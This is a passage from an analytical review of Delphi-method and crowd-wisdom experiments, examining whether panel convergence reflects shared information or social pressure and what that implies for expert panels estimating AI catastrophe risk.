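Agreement reached after feedback is weaker evidence of accuracy than independent agreement. If fifteen people give similar answers without seeing one another's, they probably have similar knowledge or share a mistake. If they agree only after feedback, they may simply have moved towards the same median. Suppose that a panel's first-round error is typically half its standard deviation. Panel A starts with a standard deviation of 1 and an expected error of 0.5, while panel B starts with a standard deviation of 2 and an expected error of 1. Feedback then halves panel B's standard deviation but reduces its error only to 0.9. Panel B now has the same spread that panel A had at the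 start, but nearly twice the error. In this case, panel B's first-round spread is a better guide to its final error than its final spread is.

After three rounds in Häder's panels, the true value lay outside the full range of answers on 12 of the 58 tasks and outside the middle 80% of answers on 22 (38%). Anyone who read that middle band as having an 80% chance of containing the truth would have been badly overconfident. Häder does not give the same figures for the first round, so it is unclear how much convergence contributed to these misses.

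Dalkey found another way to gauge a group's accuracy without knowing the true answer. In several experiments, students rated their confidence or competence on each question. Selecting the students who rated themselves highest did not produce a more accurate subgroup. But the group tended to do better on questions where its average rating was high, even among questions with a similar spread of answers. People seemed to be better at recognising which questions were hard than which of them knew the most. It is unknown whether experts can do this for long-range questions about AI, since testing it would require many such questions to be settled.

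### Later reviews and their critics

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments that compared Delphi panels with statistical groups, whose members answer independently and have their answers averaged. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Against ordinary interacting groups, it was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it did better than other structured procedures.

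If Delphi made no difference, and each study that wasn't a tie was equally likely to go either way, a score of 12 to 2 or better against averaging would occur less than 1% of the time, and a score of 5 to 1 or better against discussion would occur about 11% of the time. Counting wins ignores the size of the gain and gives small studies as much weight as large ones. The advantage over averaging is therefore fairly well supported, though it may be small, and the advantage over discussion is uncertain.

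The count also depends on which studies are included. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) left out two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, and the score against interacting groups fell to 3 to 1.

In one experiment, 227 students answered ten questions with percentages. The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi groups, 5.9 for nominal groups (whose members write down estimates, talk, and then write down new ones), and 7.2 for ordinary meetings. The overall differences between methods were not statistically significant, although Delphi did significantly better than meetings on two questions and significantly worse on none.

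Delphi did significantly beat the average of its own members' first estimates. Unlike most of the RAND groups, these students saw one another's individual estimates and comments, so the gain may come partly from richer feedback. It may also come partly from how Graefe and Armstrong measured it, because they compared the median of the second-round answers with the mean of the first-round ones. Most groups had only four to six people, so one wild guess could shift the mean a lot while barely affecting the median.

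Woudenberg had been more sceptical in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), which reviewed 14 studies. According to Graefe and Armstrong, Woudenberg found only a slight advantage for Delphi over unstructured groups. Häder quotes Woudenberg's conclusion that accuracy depended largely on other things, such as the group leader's ability, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions. Delphi panels could therefore score better without feedback being the reason, if their organisers also wrote clearer questions and ran their sessions more carefully. This is hard to check because, as Armstrong (1999) pointed out in *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, researchers had run few validation studies and often left out the relevant conditions.

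Sackman went much further in 1974. After examining about 150 Delphi studies, he charged that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and recommended that companies and governments stop using it until someone had established it experimentally. Much of his case concerns poor practice, such as vague questions, arbitrary choices of experts and snap judgments on complex issues. He was right that most applications had no way of checking their forecasts. But he judged Delphi against professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, and did not compare it systematically with other forecasting methods. His critique is reason to distrust many Delphi studies, but it does not show that averaging a panel's first answers would have worked better. Sackman himself considered it suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were probably invalid.

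### Whether students can stand in for experts

Defenders of Delphi reply that these experiments hardly test the method. Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi*, argued that the typical laboratory Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea, partly because experimenters did not control how much panelists knew relative to one another. Students asked about telephones in Africa have much the same general knowledge, so they have little to teach one another, and they cannot share even that if they see only a median. As quoted by Häder, they wrote, "By limiting the scope of feedback one limits the scope for improvements."

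The point about knowledge is strong because Dalkey's explanation requires some panelists to know more than others and to revise their answers less. A panel whose members all knew equally little would converge without becoming more accurate. The tasks were also very different. Dalkey's students were most accurate when they had about thirty seconds per question, which is too little time for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

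Dalkey's own evidence on thin feedback is discouraging. In the comparison with discussion, students with extreme answers gave reasons, which the organisers passed on. The group's answers were most accurate in round two and became less accurate after that. There was no control group, so the reasons may not have caused the decline. Dalkey then ran a controlled test. One group wrote reasons for any second-round answer outside the middle half and saw a summary of them before round three, while another group saw only medians and quartiles. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate.

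However, these reasons came from people who were mostly guessing. Dalkey called the additional feedback more opinion piled on opinion, and noted that no experiment had fed back hard information. A specialist's account of a failure that the other panelists have never come across would give them information rather than just another opinion. Later experimenters have tested written rationales more directly.

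Some evidence suggests that students are not such poor substitutes for experts. Sackman found considerable evidence that the opinions of experts and laypeople were often indistinguishable. He meant this as a criticism of Delphi, but if he was right, the student experiments are more relevant. Campbell's forecasters were also students, and they produced one of the best results for Delphi on a task that resembled real forecasting.

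If student panels are too unlike expert panels to be used as evidence against Delphi, they can't be used as evidence for it either, which rules out most of the evidence that feedback improves accuracy. Experts may know more that is worth sharing, but they also have reputations and published positions to defend. On a panel about AI risk, the people who keep their original estimates may be the best informed, or they may be the ones who have argued for their figure in public. In the second case, everyone else's revisions would move the average towards the estimates of the most committed panelists, without necessarily making it more accurate.

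### What a gain in accuracy leaves open

Even a large and reliable gain in accuracy would not show why people changed their answers, because giving in to an accurate median improves an answer as much as learning from it does. Learning can also make answers worse. Students who rightly believe that the others know as much as they do should move towards the median, but when the median is badly wrong, some of them will end up further from the truth. So neither the 89 medians that improved nor the 51 that became less accurate show whether students were learning or giving in to social pressure.

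Either information or social pressure could also explain the difference between holdouts and swingers. Häder suggests that people can judge roughly how reliable their own answers are and pay more attention to the group when they are unsure, which would be a sensible way to learn. But Dalkey found that the correlation between people's self-ratings and their accuracy ranged from 0.07 in some groups to 0.65 in others, so people can't be relied on to judge this well. Unsure people may also be the most uncomfortable about standing out.

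Dalkey's best evidence of learning is that, among students whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. Social pressure from the median does not readily explain that difference. The median itself had a much larger effect, which could come from either learning or social pressure, because the feedback accurately summarized the group's answers and so gave students both evidence about the truth and a reminder of who was out of line with the group.

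## Experiments that change what panelists are shown

Experimenters have a better chance of separating learning from social pressure if they vary the feedback panelists receive. They can withhold it, replace it with a made-up figure, or add reasons and facts to it, and then compare how panelists' answers change.

### Asking again without feedback

RAND's small control groups suggested that asking again without feedback produces some convergence but no gain in accuracy.

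In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) had 52 students in a computer laboratory answer five multiple-choice questions ten times each. Students connected to others saw those students' answers but not their identities, while unconnected students saw only their own last answer. Girard and colleagues concluded from the unconnected students that people were unlikely to improve just by having longer to think. If that is right, reconsidering is a poor explanation for the accuracy gains reported in Delphi experiments, at least on questions with a definite answer. It may still explain some of the convergence, which this experiment did not measure.

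*Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* (Boje and Murnighan, 1982) compared groups with people working alone. In the experiment, 324 undergraduates estimated the answers to four problems over three trials, in groups of 3, 7 or 11. Some groups exchanged feedback face to face and others in writing. Averages of randomly drawn individual estimates were somewhat more accurate than the answers from either kind of group. Everyone became more confident over the three trials.

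This result goes against Rowe and Wright's review, where Delphi beat simple averaging in most studies. Bolger and colleagues also point out that the experiment had at most seven groups in any condition, and calculate that a proper comparison of groups of 5 and 9 would take sixty of each, or 840 people. Still, confidence rose even though the students' groups had done no better than an average of separate guesses.

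### Reporting a false group answer

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes three studies in which organisers gave panelists fictitious first-round results. Each time, the average second-round answer moved towards those results. OBrien concluded that organisers could use Delphi to guide opinion as well as collect it, which is close to Sackman's charge of group suggestion.

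Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) report one such experiment in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*. Their 21 participants, members of a transport planning class, rated the importance of nine goals for an imaginary two-mile transport link on a nine-point scale. They then saw a histogram and the mean rating for each goal, and rated the goals again. For one goal, keeping construction and operating costs low, the experimenters redrew the histogram so that the group seemed to have rated the goal much less important than it really had. They chose this goal partly because the participants had largely agreed on it, so the false result would surprise them.

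Several participants lowered their ratings. Scheibe and colleagues measured the change in each histogram between rounds as a net number of people moving. Between the first two rounds, the cost goal changed the most, by the equivalent of 8 of the 21 participants (38%). The typical change for the other eight goals, which had accurate feedback, was about 20%, or four people. The false histogram therefore seems to have moved people, but perhaps half that number would have moved anyway. Only one goal's feedback was altered, so it is also possible that ratings of cost were simply less settled than the rest.

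Most of the shift disappeared in round three, after participants saw an accurate histogram of their round-two ratings. The mean rating was 6.14 in round one and 5.86 in round four, a total difference of about six points across the 21 participants.

Scheibe and colleagues also looked at how often people changed their ratings of the other eight goals. The further a rating was from the most common one, the more likely it was to move towards the centre. But about 15% of people changed their rating even when it already matched the most common one, which gives a rough estimate of how often ratings change for reasons other than the group's influence.

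### What following a false figure proves

Suppose a panel's true median for the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%, the organisers report 20%, and the median then rises to 15%. The other panelists' knowledge can't have caused the rise, because most of them never gave such a high figure. If a control group that received no feedback stayed near 5%, second thoughts can't have caused it either. The reported number itself must have caused the rise, and an accidental reporting error would have had the same effect.

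The rise would not show that anyone gave in to social pressure, because a panelist who trusts the organisers has the same reason to revise after a false median as after a true one. Informational and normative influence both depend on what panelists believe the others think, so a convincing false median could act through either.

The return to the original ratings in Scheibe and colleagues' experiment has the same ambiguity. They suggest that participants saw the group moving back towards their first answer and no longer felt far from the mean, which would fit people who had never really changed their minds. But anyone who took the false histogram as evidence should also have discarded it after seeing a true one that contradicted it.

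Comparing honest and false feedback is more informative. One group of panelists could be shown a true median and another an invented one, with both groups' answers starting equally far from the median they see. If both groups move halfway, they cannot tell a good median from a bad one. If panelists move halfway to the true median but only a quarter of the way to the false one, their own knowledge must be helping them resist. Dalkey found that the truth pulled answers weakly, which suggests that people have a little of this resistance.

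Scheibe and colleagues' result may exaggerate the social pressure on a panel that estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is a question of fact, at least in principle. No fact settles how important construction costs are, so a group's mean rating is at most evidence of what colleagues consider reasonable. People who follow that rating are more likely to be fitting in than people who follow a group's estimate of the number of telephones in Africa.

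### Signs of agreement on paper

After the last round, Scheibe and colleagues asked participants about the exercise. Those whose ratings had conformed most closely to the majority in round three tended to be less satisfied with the results and reported more difficulty taking ideas from the feedback and getting their own across. The researchers suspected that anonymity had encouraged some people to capitulate, "but only on paper", and that these people might later return to their original views.

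This is some of the most direct evidence of normative influence in a Delphi. People who had learned from their colleagues would presumably have said the feedback taught them something. However, the experimenters tested many correlations on only 21 people, so a few would probably have looked strong by chance. They also ran the first three ratings in a single two-hour session, which left little time for writing reasons. Most of the feedback was histograms, so people who reported finding no ideas in it may just have been describing it accurately.

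OBrien cites two studies, by Barnette and colleagues and by Uhl, in which convergence tended to fade when more time passed between rounds. Social pressure could explain this, but so could forgotten arguments or outside events. Barnette and colleagues also suggested that rounds after the first reduced variance but otherwise added little useful information.

OBrien's review contains mixed evidence about where any pressure comes from. In Campbell's study, the results of the Delphi varied with panelists' personalities, especially with how much they needed to feel included and liked. That is easier to explain if some of them were trying to fit in. But OBrien counted 19 studies that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones, and 13 of them found no difference in the answers. Most of the other six found differences of little practical importance. Fear of the organisers' opinion therefore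 probably has little effect on how people answer. Unlike a Delphi, though, an ordinary questionnaire does not tell people that they disagree with everyone else before asking them to answer again.

### Adding reasons and facts

If panels converge through information, better information should produce better revisions. Dalkey's early test of written reasons did not support this, but those reasons contained little hard information.

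Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups twenty general-knowledge questions and varied the feedback. Replacing the median and quartiles with individual percentiles did not improve accuracy. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, and people also changed more of their answers.

More detail about other people's opinions made no difference, while information about the question itself did. This is good evidence that panelists can learn from relevant information. But the organisers chose and supplied the decisive fact. In a real panel, somebody has to know that fact, recognise that it is decisive and bother to write it down. The other panelists then have to pick it out from weaker arguments.

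Reasons can also make people more willing to accept a number without making the number more accurate. Bolger and colleagues cite an experiment by Von Swol and Sniezek in which people accepted numerical advice more readily when it came with reasons. Written reasons increased acceptance more than reasons given face to face. If social pressure were the main cause, an adviser in the room should have had more influence than a written explanation. The result suggests that people were responding to the reasons, but it doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

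### Confidence and being in the minority

In a 2011 study, also led by Bolger, forecasters predicted the results of Australian rules football matches in Delphi-like groups. Less confident forecasters and those in the minority were more likely to change their forecasts. Each finding could reflect either learning or social pressure.

The study also shows how hard it is to judge whether such changes are improvements. A sensible forecast can be wrong because a favourite happens to lose, so the researchers compared the forecasts with the expectations of expert sports pundits instead of the results. This reduces the role of luck, but it counts a move towards conventional expert opinion as an improvement.

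Girard and colleagues used payments to measure confidence. Their students earned 10 tokens for a right answer, 6 for "I am not sure" and nothing for a wrong answer. Someone who cares only about the average payout should therefore give an answer only if they think it is more than 60% likely to be right. The experimenters paid for the first answer and for one later answer chosen at random.

Students who were right the first time gave the right answer about 90% of the time afterward. About half of those who first said they were not sure were right by the tenth attempt, compared with only about a quarter of those who first gave a wrong answer. The students who already knew the answer mostly kept it and those who admitted they didn't know gained the most, which is close to what the information explanation predicts.

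The experiment also shows that informational influence can spread mistakes. Two of the questions were logic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The harder one, a card puzzle about what follows from a rule, drew more confident wrong answers than any other question. Students could have solved these puzzles alone by reasoning carefully, but they still followed one another. Girard and colleagues concluded that social influence made the errors worse.

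Students earned nothing by agreeing and the answers were anonymous, so those who copied a wrong majority were probably trying to be right. A panel on AI risk that converges because its members sincerely trust one another's judgment can go wrong in the same way. The organisers can't tell whether the question is one that most experts get wrong at first, because nobody can check the answer yet.

### A majority against everyone

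The 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues, in which every participant faced a two-to-one majority, also tested the effect of group size. First, 30 people gave answers and rationales for the ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Each of the 252 participants then saw 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 of these answers with their rationales, simulating a group of 7 to 19 people.

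Whether people had said yes or no to a question, they saw real people's answers with a majority disagreeing with them. The majority therefore did not indicate which answer was correct.

The experimenters also varied how diverse the arguments were. In the low-diversity condition, everyone on the same side gave a version of the same rationale. In the high-diversity condition, each side had three different rationales, which the experimenters repeated to fill the larger groups. Enlarging the group therefore mostly added people without adding arguments, so the experimenters could test whether participants responded to the number of opponents or to their arguments.

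Neither the number of arguments nor group size had much effect on how often participants changed their answers. Even in the condition with the most revision, they changed just over one answer in ten. Showing three arguments on each side instead of one made no overall difference. Group size had a U-shaped effect: people changed fewer answers in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, then more again as groups grew from 13 to 19. Group size mattered less when the arguments were less diverse.

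Bolger and colleagues had expected an inverted U, if any curve. They suggest that people in small groups weighed the arguments, people in medium-sized groups had too much to read, and people in the largest groups gave up and followed the majority. If so, enlarging a panel could lead its members to conform instead of learning from each other. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they didn't observe how anyone reached a decision. The experiment also divided only 252 people among ten conditions. Each condition had about 250 answers, of which no more than about 30 changed. The U-shape should be replicated before anyone uses it to choose a panel's size.

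The low rate of change is more informative. Participants were on average about 77% confident in their first answers. Suppose that confidence was justified, and each of the other people had an independent 60% chance of being right. Each extra person who disagrees then multiplies the odds against the participant's answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The table shows how confident the participant should remain.

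| Group size | Others against | Others in favour | Justified confidence in first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 13 | 8 | 4 | 40% |
| 16 | 10 | 5 | 31% |
| 19 | 12 | 6 | 23% |

On these assumptions, a typical participant should keep their answer in a group of 7, be undecided in a group of 10 and switch in any larger group. Most participants kept their answers at every size. They may have noticed that the same few arguments kept recurring and reasonably concluded that the others were not independent. Otherwise, they gave other people's views too little weight, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's calorie estimators did. In either case, a two-to-one majority of strangers put very little effective pressure on them.

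Neither group size nor diversity affected how much accuracy improved, and across the ten questions about as many changes made answers worse as made them better. People may still have learned something, since those who started out wrong switched at a higher rate. The initial majority was right on eight questions and opinion was evenly split on the other two, so more people started out right than wrong. For example, if 70 out of 100 people start out right and five from each side switch, the number of right answers stays the same, but 7% of those who were right have switched, compared with 17% of those who were wrong.

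Since everyone faced the same majority, pressure alone does not explain why people with wrong answers would switch more readily. They may have recognised that the arguments against them were better. This is only a rough inference from the overall balance of changes, and the pattern didn't hold for every question. On one, far more people switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Still, the overall pattern matches what Dalkey found among students whose answers were equally far from the median.

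Real Delphi panels usually change their answers much more than this, as Bolger and colleagues acknowledge. One likely reason is that participants in the experiment could only answer yes or no. Someone who became less sure of a yes still counted as unchanged, whereas a panelist giving probabilities would register a revision by moving from 30% to 20%. The participants were also strangers recruited online, with no lasting connection to the people whose answers they read.

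This may partly explain why confidence did not predict change here, although it had among the football forecasters. Scheibe and colleagues had found only sketchy evidence that confidence mattered. Self-reported confidence seems an unreliable sign of who will change their answers, perhaps because it reflects temperament as well as knowledge.

### Experts with a position to defend

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, who had no stake in the answers. Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori (2016), in *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds*, studied a real panel evaluating reforms to agriculture and forestry policy. Its members saw both numbers and arguments from the previous round.

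As in the football study, the majority's position encouraged panelists to change their opinions. Panelists who reacted very strongly to the arguments in the feedback tended to keep theirs. When evaluating the agricultural measures, representatives of interest groups were also more likely to keep their opinions than panelists from government, research and non-governmental organisations. Makkonen and colleagues found no sign that age, gender, education or other kinds of expertise made a difference.

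If learning fully explained the changes, willingness to change should depend on what people know. Interest-group representatives may know more about the policies that affect their members, which would justify holding firm. But they also answer to those members, and anonymity does not release them from a view they hold as part of their job. The study had no control group and did not randomly assign roles, so it can't separate these reasons.

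For a panel on AI risk, the closest equivalents would be employees of AI companies and staff of organisations that campaign about AI. If they keep their estimates while independent academics move toward the majority, the final median will depend heavily on how many of each the organisers invited. An analyst who sees two stable clusters in the last round should check whether the clusters match the panelists' employers before concluding that they reflect two bodies of evidence.

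### Dissenters who leave

Some panelists stop answering. OBrien mentions one Delphi that lost about 80% of its participants and two others in which only about 30% of questionnaires came back. Panelists in another study complained about the length and number of the questionnaires. OBrien warns that the people who stay may be a strongly self-selected group.

Dissenters have particular reasons to leave. They have more work than other panelists because they have to justify unusual answers, and they may also conclude that the exercise is heading towards a result they don't want their names attached to.

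One expert's departure can make a panel look closer to agreement even if nobody changes their mind. In the earlier example, five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. When all five moved halfway to the median, the standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 9.3 percentage points. If the expert who said 50% leaves instead and the others keep their original estimates, it falls to 7.6. The mean also drops from 15.6% to 7%, and the median from 5% to 3.5%.

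High drop-out rates show only that a panel could appear to converge because dissenters left. If panelists leave because they are busy, whatever their views, the panel gets smaller without becoming more uniform. To distinguish these cases, an analyst has to compare the first-round answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed, and measure convergence only among people who answered in both rounds. The final aggregate would still leave out whatever the missing dissenters knew.

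### How much of the convergence each cause explains

No experiment in this section measures what percentage of convergence comes from information and what percentage from social pressure. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign similar panels to receive no feedback, a true median, a false median or written reasons, and use the same questions and measure of spread throughout. Each experiment tested one or two of these comparisons, with different people and tasks.

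The results still suggest a rough ranking of the causes of convergence in these experiments. The largest part probably came from people moving towards the reported number. They did so even when the number was false and reflected no real knowledge, and in Dalkey's data distance from the median mattered much more than distance from the truth. Second thoughts and random changes probably account for a smaller part. Scheibe and colleagues' figure of 15% suggests this part is too large to ignore, though random changes can widen a panel's answers as well as narrow them. The exchange of knowledge seems to account for the least. It was most visible when the organisers supplied a relevant fact, and there are only faint signs of it when panelists exchanged opinions and ordinary arguments.

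It is much less certain how much of the number's influence comes from trust and how much from social pressure. The best evidence for trust is that students in Girard and colleagues' study influenced one another strongly even though they were anonymous and were paid only for being right. The best evidence for pressure is that people who conformed in Scheibe and colleagues' panel were dissatisfied, on a question about values that had no right answer. Participants in Bolger and colleagues' 2023 experiment barely responded to either. These results conflict less than they seem to if trust matters more when people are rewarded for accuracy and pressure matters more when there is no correct answer.

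An AI-risk panel falls between these settings. Its questions have true answers, but the organisers usually can't reward members for answering correctly, and the members may have positions to defend. Findings from paid, anonymous students therefore probably overstate how much of such a panel's convergence comes from trust in other people's judgment.

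## Experiments on social influence in groups and crowds

Psychologists were studying how groups sway their members before anyone ran experiments on Delphi. In the best-known case, Solomon Asch (1951) asked people to match the lengths of lines after the others in the room had all given the same wrong answer. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) recounts that people were willing to give an obviously false answer once they saw that everyone else disagreed with them. The right answer was easy to see, so the others' answers were poor evidence about the lines. The natural explanation is that people wanted to fit in, though some may have doubted their own eyes.

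In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated the experiment with people who could see each other as they answered and with people who answered anonymously. According to Becker, people conformed in both conditions, but significantly less when they were anonymous.

The gap between the two conditions shows roughly how much being seen adds to conformity. The cause of the remaining conformity is less clear. Deutsch and Gerard designed the anonymous condition to isolate informational influence, but it may not have removed all social pressure.

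Anonymity is worth having on a panel, but social pressure is probably less important on an AI-risk panel than in Asch's experiment. Asch's majority was unanimous, whereas a histogram of AI-risk estimates usually shows a wide spread, so a dissenter is not alone. Estimating AI risk is also far harder than comparing lines, so panelists have a much better reason to treat other people's answers as evidence.

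### People who move too little

Experiments on advice usually find that people move too little towards the group, whereas they would move too far if they simply gave in to it. In Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's experiment, people estimating calories saw five other estimates alongside their own. They kept their first answer about half the time, and their final answers were an average of 27 calories from their first and about 100 from each of the other five. These final answers were slightly less accurate than the average of two randomly drawn estimates would have been, even though people had six to use.

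In earlier experiments by Yaniv and Milyavsky, people gave others' opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight. If panelists do the same, doubling the size of a panel will hardly change how far each panelist's estimate moves.

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but see only the conclusions of others. Written rationales might then reduce the imbalance more than additional numbers would. Leaving out the first round would probably not help. In a second experiment, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel never asked for a first estimate, but people who knew which food they were judging still did worse than people who didn't (an average error of 76 calories against 66). They apparently formed an opinion anyway, and they were also more confident.

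These results are good evidence against the idea that people just follow the group, but the average of 27 calories includes all the cases in which people did not change their answer. When they did change it, they moved by about 56 calories on average. A panel could likewise contain some members who ignore the feedback and others who give way to it. The advice also came from strangers identified by number, so there was no real group to fit in with.

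### Narrower answers from a group that is no better

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this kind of movement helps the group as a whole. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and had each student answer each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's mean for two of the questions, everyone's answers for two others, and nothing for the remaining two. The researchers paid for accuracy in every round and offered no reward for agreeing.

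Students' answers converged strongly when they saw feedback and changed little when they did not. The groups' error barely changed in either case. Students who saw feedback also became more confident than those who did not, even though their groups were hardly any more accurate.

Lorenz and colleagues also measured how central the truth was among the 12 answers. They scored a group 6 if the truth lay between its two middle answers, and 0 if it lay outside the whole range. Feedback lowered this score by about one point, and by more when students saw only the mean. The score can fall even if the group's central answer is no worse. In the earlier example, five experts say 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. If the evidence best supports 20%, the second-highest answer in round one is correct. After everyone moves halfway to the median, only one answer is above 20% and the other four are below it, although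 the median is still 5%.

The finding that groups did not improve depends on how one combines their answers. Most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the answers. The table shows how much this choice matters for three of the questions, using everyone's first answers.

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
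|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Zurich's population gain in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |

The groups given a mean saw the arithmetic mean, which was usually well above both the truth and the typical answer. It pulled low answers upwards, which Lorenz and colleagues think explains the slight fall in error in those groups. If so, the small improvement came from how the answers were distributed and had little to do with what anyone knew. The choice of feedback may matter less for accuracy elsewhere. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found comparable gains whether people saw all the estimates or only their average.

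In the Zurich data, students' first answers varied more when they were not going to see one another's estimates. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students who expected others to see their answers may have answered more cautiously because they felt uneasy about being too far from the rest. The difference came mainly from the crime questions, and the researchers did not design the experiment to test it. But if the explanation is right, some conformity happens before the first round ends, and comparing rounds cannot detect it.

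### Equal influence and a central person

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a larger experiment. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed them in groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, then had two chances to revise their answers. In the equal-influence networks, each person saw the average answer of four others. In the centralised networks, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person, who saw the average of theirs. Control groups saw no one else's answers.

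The table compares the 13 equal-influence networks with the eight control groups. The unit is the standard deviation of people's first answers to each question.

| Measure | Equal influence, before | Equal influence, after | Control, before | Control, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average error of individuals | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

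The mean improved on average in 12 of the 13 networks. Becker reports that the median's error also fell, from 0.76 to 0.67, and argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect improvements of this size.

The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. In the equal-influence networks, the spread fell by 43% but the error of the mean fell by only about 10%, so the error rose from about 70% of the spread before feedback to about 110% afterwards. Judging the group's reliability by how closely its members agreed would have been more misleading after feedback than before, as Lorenz and colleagues warned and Dalkey had found at RAND.

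The type of question may matter too. According to the figures in Becker and colleagues' appendix, the error of the mean fell by an average of 0.10 in the seven networks that estimated percentages, but by less than 0.04 in the six that estimated quantities such as calories and prices. Quantity questions are closer to those in Zurich, where the group's error hardly changed. But Becker and colleagues recruited the two sets of participants differently, so the type of question may not explain the difference.

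In the centralised networks, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first answer was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. The central person was on the right side in 30 of the 57 usable cases, about what one would expect from picking someone at random. Concentrated influence therefore produced larger gains and larger losses than equal influence.

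A Delphi that reports a median has no central person of this kind, but it could gain one if organisers circulate a single long rationale or panelists recognise a famous colleague's argument.

### Whether accurate people revise less

Becker and colleagues argue that the mean improved in the equal-influence networks because less accurate people revised their answers more, as Dalkey's swingers had. The correlation between the error of people's first answers and the size of their revisions was 0.41.

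Simple conformity would produce some of that correlation, because people with large errors tend to be far from the group. Among people equally far from the average they saw, the correlation was still 0.25. This matches Dalkey's best evidence of learning and comes from a much larger sample.

People still gave their own answers too much weight. About four in five revisions fell between a person's previous answer and the average they saw. In those revisions, people gave their own answer an average weight of 63% the first time and 74% the second. Someone who sees the average answer of four other equally well-informed people should give their own answer only 20%, and even someone who sees just one other person's answer should give their own only 50%.

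Becker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's error on one type of question and their error on another (0.04 for quantities and 0.03 for percentages), so the accurate people were not generally better estimators. People who held firm seem to have had some sense that their answer to that particular question was good. Organisers could not have improved the result on questions like these by picking the best estimators in advance and giving them more influence.

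Later rounds may also add little. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions three times. Their median error on a 100-point scale fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw other people's answers, then only to 9.8 in the third round.

### The same data with a different measure

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let people talk as well as see others' estimates. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions, such as the height of the world's tallest building. Each of the three conditions had 92 to 96 students. In two of them, students saw the first estimates of a group of 8 to 10 people, discussed the question in an online chat for 90 seconds, and answered again. In the third, they simply answered twice.

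Students who had talked became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, and those who had worked alone did not improve on any. For the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet), the median error fell from 1,723 to 1,148 feet among students paid for their own accuracy, from 2,093 to 948 feet among those paid for their group's accuracy, and from 1,770 to 1,673 feet among those working alone.

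These results seem to contradict the Zurich experiment, so Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed its data. They had measured error as the distance between an estimate and the truth, while Lorenz and colleagues had used the logarithm of the ratio between the two. If the truth is 100, guesses of 50 and 200 are equally wrong on the logarithmic measure, but 200 is twice as wrong in plain distance. Reducing large overestimates therefore counts as a greater improvement when error is measured by plain distance. With their own measure and statistical tests, Gürçay and colleagues found that feedback had helped in Zurich as well. When they used the logarithmic measure, their own data led to virtually the same conclusions as the Zurich data.

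A second difference is that Gürçay and colleagues' main tests compared the errors of individuals, whereas Lorenz and colleagues were asking about the group's combined answer. If the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker cites a reanalysis by Farrell (2011) that found this in the Zurich data. Exchanging estimates should therefore help an official who picks one panelist as an adviser, but an official who uses the panel's median may gain very little from it.

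Gürçay and colleagues also found that the most accurate person in each group moved less than the others on 75% of the questions, and that the least accurate moved more on every question. This is weaker evidence of learning than the network experiment provides, because they did not compare people who were equally far from the group. The least accurate people were probably outliers, who would move most even if they were only conforming.

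Confidence rose consistently in Zurich but not in this experiment, though the two teams asked different questions. Students in Zurich rated how certain they were, while students in Pennsylvania guessed how many members of their group would do worse than they would. Because everyone in a group can become more certain but not everyone can move up the ranking, the Pennsylvania question could easily miss a general rise in confidence.

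The chat logs provide only weak evidence about whether people were exchanging knowledge. Groups did better when members offered more estimates or changed their estimates, but offering information that others lacked did not significantly predict accuracy. The comments together explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and the raters who classified them agreed no better than chance about when someone was changing an estimate.

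### How the first answers affect the result

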